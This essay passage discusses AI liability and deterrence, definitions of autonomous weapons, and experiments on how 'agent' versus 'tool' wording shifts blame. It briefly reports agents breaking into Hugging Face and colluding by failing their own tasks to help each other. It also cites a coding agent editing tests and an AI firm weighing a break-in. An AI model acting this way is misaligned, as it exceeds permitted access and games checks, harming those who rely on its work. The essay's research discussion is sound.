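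Suppose an A-corp could gain $100,000 by breaking into a rival's network, with a 30% chance of getting caught and having to pay $500,000. The expected cost is 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000, so a system whose goal was to keep its resources would leave the rival alone. If the A-corp owned only $200,000, it couldn't lose more than that, so the expected cost would fall to $60,000 and the break-in would be worth the risk. An owner could therefore weaken the deterrent by keeping the company poor. Ohio's bill would address this tactic in ordinary companies by letting victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately given its AI subsidiary too little money. But it would also rule out A-corps by barring AI systems from managing a company or bearing liability.

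Arbel and colleagues call their reasoning "purely pragmatic". They say that AI systems make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, but their argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious or feel desire. It requires only that an AI change its behaviour when it expects a penalty to get in the way of its goal. This takes some intelligence in the instrumental sense, which a thermostat lacks, so a thermostat can't be deterred. The goal doesn't have to be good, and a fraudulent chatbot that planned ahead could respond to fines just as well as an honest one.

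It is less certain that present agents would respond to penalties. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were willing to fail their own tasks to help the others, so a penalty on only one of them might have changed very little. Arbel and colleagues could say that this is why the law needs thick identity, since the penalty should fall on the whole group that shares a goal, but the group would then have to own something it could lose.

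### Defining autonomous weapons

Governments and scholars have argued for more than a decade about what an autonomous weapon is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a "standard" view, shared by the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross, that it is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Some landmines and missile interceptors have met this description for decades. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad, since it could include dogs trained for combat and even human soldiers. A chatbot that picked people online and sent them propaganda might also count, and they think it unhelpful to group such a chatbot with a drone armed with missiles. The fraudulent chatbot in Case A works in much the same way as the propaganda chatbot.

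Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a more demanding definition, in which an autonomous weapon is an "artificial agent" that can, among other things, change its own internal states to achieve a goal. Lundgren and Wood object to the word "agent". They argue that an agent must be able to take responsibility for its choices, and that courts rely on this when they treat a competent adult differently from a child. No existing machine can take responsibility in this way, so if autonomous weapons had to be agents, rules about them would apply to nothing that armies use.

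This is a good reason to keep "agent" out of a treaty, but a drone can be an agent in the engineers' sense, which doesn't involve responsibility. Lundgren and Wood also say that definitions shouldn't decide later debates in advance, yet they treat it as settled that machines never make decisions in any philosophically relevant sense and only "execute processes". Many philosophers would dispute that.

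Demanding definitions are still a worry, because a government can use them to deny what kind of weapons it has. In 2017 the UK's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could then announce that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. A later document softened the definition. If "intelligent" were reserved for machines with good judgement, a government could similarly say that it had no intelligent weapons.

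Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a simple definition and adding details as needed. They define an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, if it is working properly, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". People can then specify how autonomous it is, which tasks it performs alone and whether it attacks people or equipment. Because the definition depends on what the weapon can do when working properly, the rules still cover a weapon that is broken or attacks the wrong target.

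They also distinguish between being a weapon and being used as one. If an insurgent disables a self-driving car's safety system and rams the gates of a military base with it, they would say he is using an autonomous car as a weapon, not that the car has become an autonomous weapon. In ordinary speech we can call the car a weapon while he is attacking with it. But a law that classified machines by their current use might apply military rules to every car of that model, or stop applying to an armed drone whenever its operators sent it out only to take photographs.

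### Experiments on wording and blame

Outside the courts, a name might change whom people blame. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500. The auction house said an artificial intelligence had created it. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the picture, though the collective appears to have reused, with few changes, code written by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer.

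Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used a similar story to test the effect of wording. Some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted independently. They then rated how responsible the AI and various people were for the result, which was either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright.

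The published statistics imply that about 320 people took part. For two groups of equal size, we can estimate the size of an effect from the test statistic t and the total number of participants N:

d ≈ 2t / √N

Here d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary). For the AI's own responsibility, t was 2.59, so d is about 2 × 2.59 / 17.9, or 0.29. The same calculation gives the following results for describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool:

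| Who was responsible | Change under "agent" wording |
|---|---|
| The AI | up by about 0.29 |
| The technologist who created the learning algorithm | up by about 0.35 |
| The artist who used it | down by about 0.38 |

These effects are modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.38 standard deviations means that about 65% of the people who read the "agent" version held the artist less responsible than the average reader of the "tool" version did. The effects were larger when participants divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. The artist's share fell by about 0.60 standard deviations and the technologist's rose by about 0.49.

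The "agent" wording therefore moved responsibility away from the person who used the AI and towards the person who had made it. Critics of "rogue" who are mainly worried about developers would expect the opposite. We can't infer from this what would happen in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them running.

Epstein and colleagues point out that the experiment's "agent" story used humanlike language but also described an AI that did more on its own. Readers may therefore have responded to what the AI did rather than to what it was called.

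*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies that tested the effect of changing only the name. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "computer program", and rated what it referred to. In the second, 622 people read a short story in which something assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated an employee's phone calls. It "makes a decision autonomously" in every version, but the name varied among six technical terms and "a manager". The names affected people's views of how complex the systems were and their evaluations of them, including how much they trusted them.

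So a name can change people's opinions when everything else stays the same. But neither "tool" nor "agent" was among the ten terms, and the studies measured trust and fairness instead of blame. The second study also split its participants among fourteen versions, about 44 people in each on average, too few to reliably detect small differences between individual versions.

More recent work has studied blame but not the effect of names. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied how much agency an AI had in a story about harm. This changed how much participants blamed the AI and the human user, but had no significant effect on how much they blamed the developer. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants judged the user less harshly and the AI about the same. Participants still held developers causally responsible even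 when they thought the AI had played a leading part.

Another experiment, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, suggests that findings about art that sells well may not apply to machines that do harm. It tested 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. People generally gave a user more credit for an AI's good work if the AI had learned from the user's own writing than if it was a standard AI. For harmful work, the type of AI made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. Epstein and colleagues found no difference between good and bad outcomes in how their wording affected the credit or blame given to the artist, the technologist or the AI, but theirs was a single study of art.

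### Two risks to compare

If people call a system an agent, they may excuse someone who deserves blame. If they call it a tool, they may expect it to do only what they ask, and so may give it access it shouldn't have, such as the ability to edit the tests in Case B.

The evidence on the first risk is mixed. The experiments suggest that users have more to gain from the word "agent" than developers do. There is hardly any direct evidence on the second risk, because these experiments measured judgements such as blame, credit and trust, not the precautions people would take. Langer's results make it plausible that a name could affect precautions too, but someone who trusts a "tool" might still deny it access to important files, just as people keep a trusted electric saw away from children.

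One study could test whether the name affects how far people trust a system and whom they blame for what it does. Researchers would collect records of a real coding agent at work, including some in which it altered tests or went beyond its task in other ways. Each participant would read the first half of a record that called the system "an agent", "a tool", "software" or "an agent that this company built and this programmer is running". The versions would otherwise be identical. Participants would say how likely the system was to alter the tests and choose what it would be allowed to edit. They would then read what it did and divide 100 points of responsibility among the system, its user and its developer.

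The researchers could score each prediction by squaring its error, so that lower scores are better. If the agent did alter the tests, someone who had given this a 10% chance would score (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and someone who had given it a 60% chance would score 0.16. The researchers would need to include records in which the agent behaved well, because otherwise people would score best by always predicting misbehavior. The word "agent" might make people so suspicious that they would lock down harmless systems and lose the benefit of using them.

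The researchers would need about 180 people (16 / 0.3²) for each of the four wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size that Epstein and colleagues found. They should run the study once with ordinary adults, who might serve on juries, and once with programmers who use such systems at work and may already know what to expect. A similar study could compare calling the fraudulent chatbot a "weapon" with calling it an "agent", and ask people how quickly they would stop replying to it and whom the police should look for.

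If "tool" led to worse predictions and "agent" led people to excuse the user, a writer choosing between the two words would have to decide which mistake was worse. But the fourth wording might avoid both mistakes, because it states that the system may act on its own and names the company and the programmer who are accountable for it.
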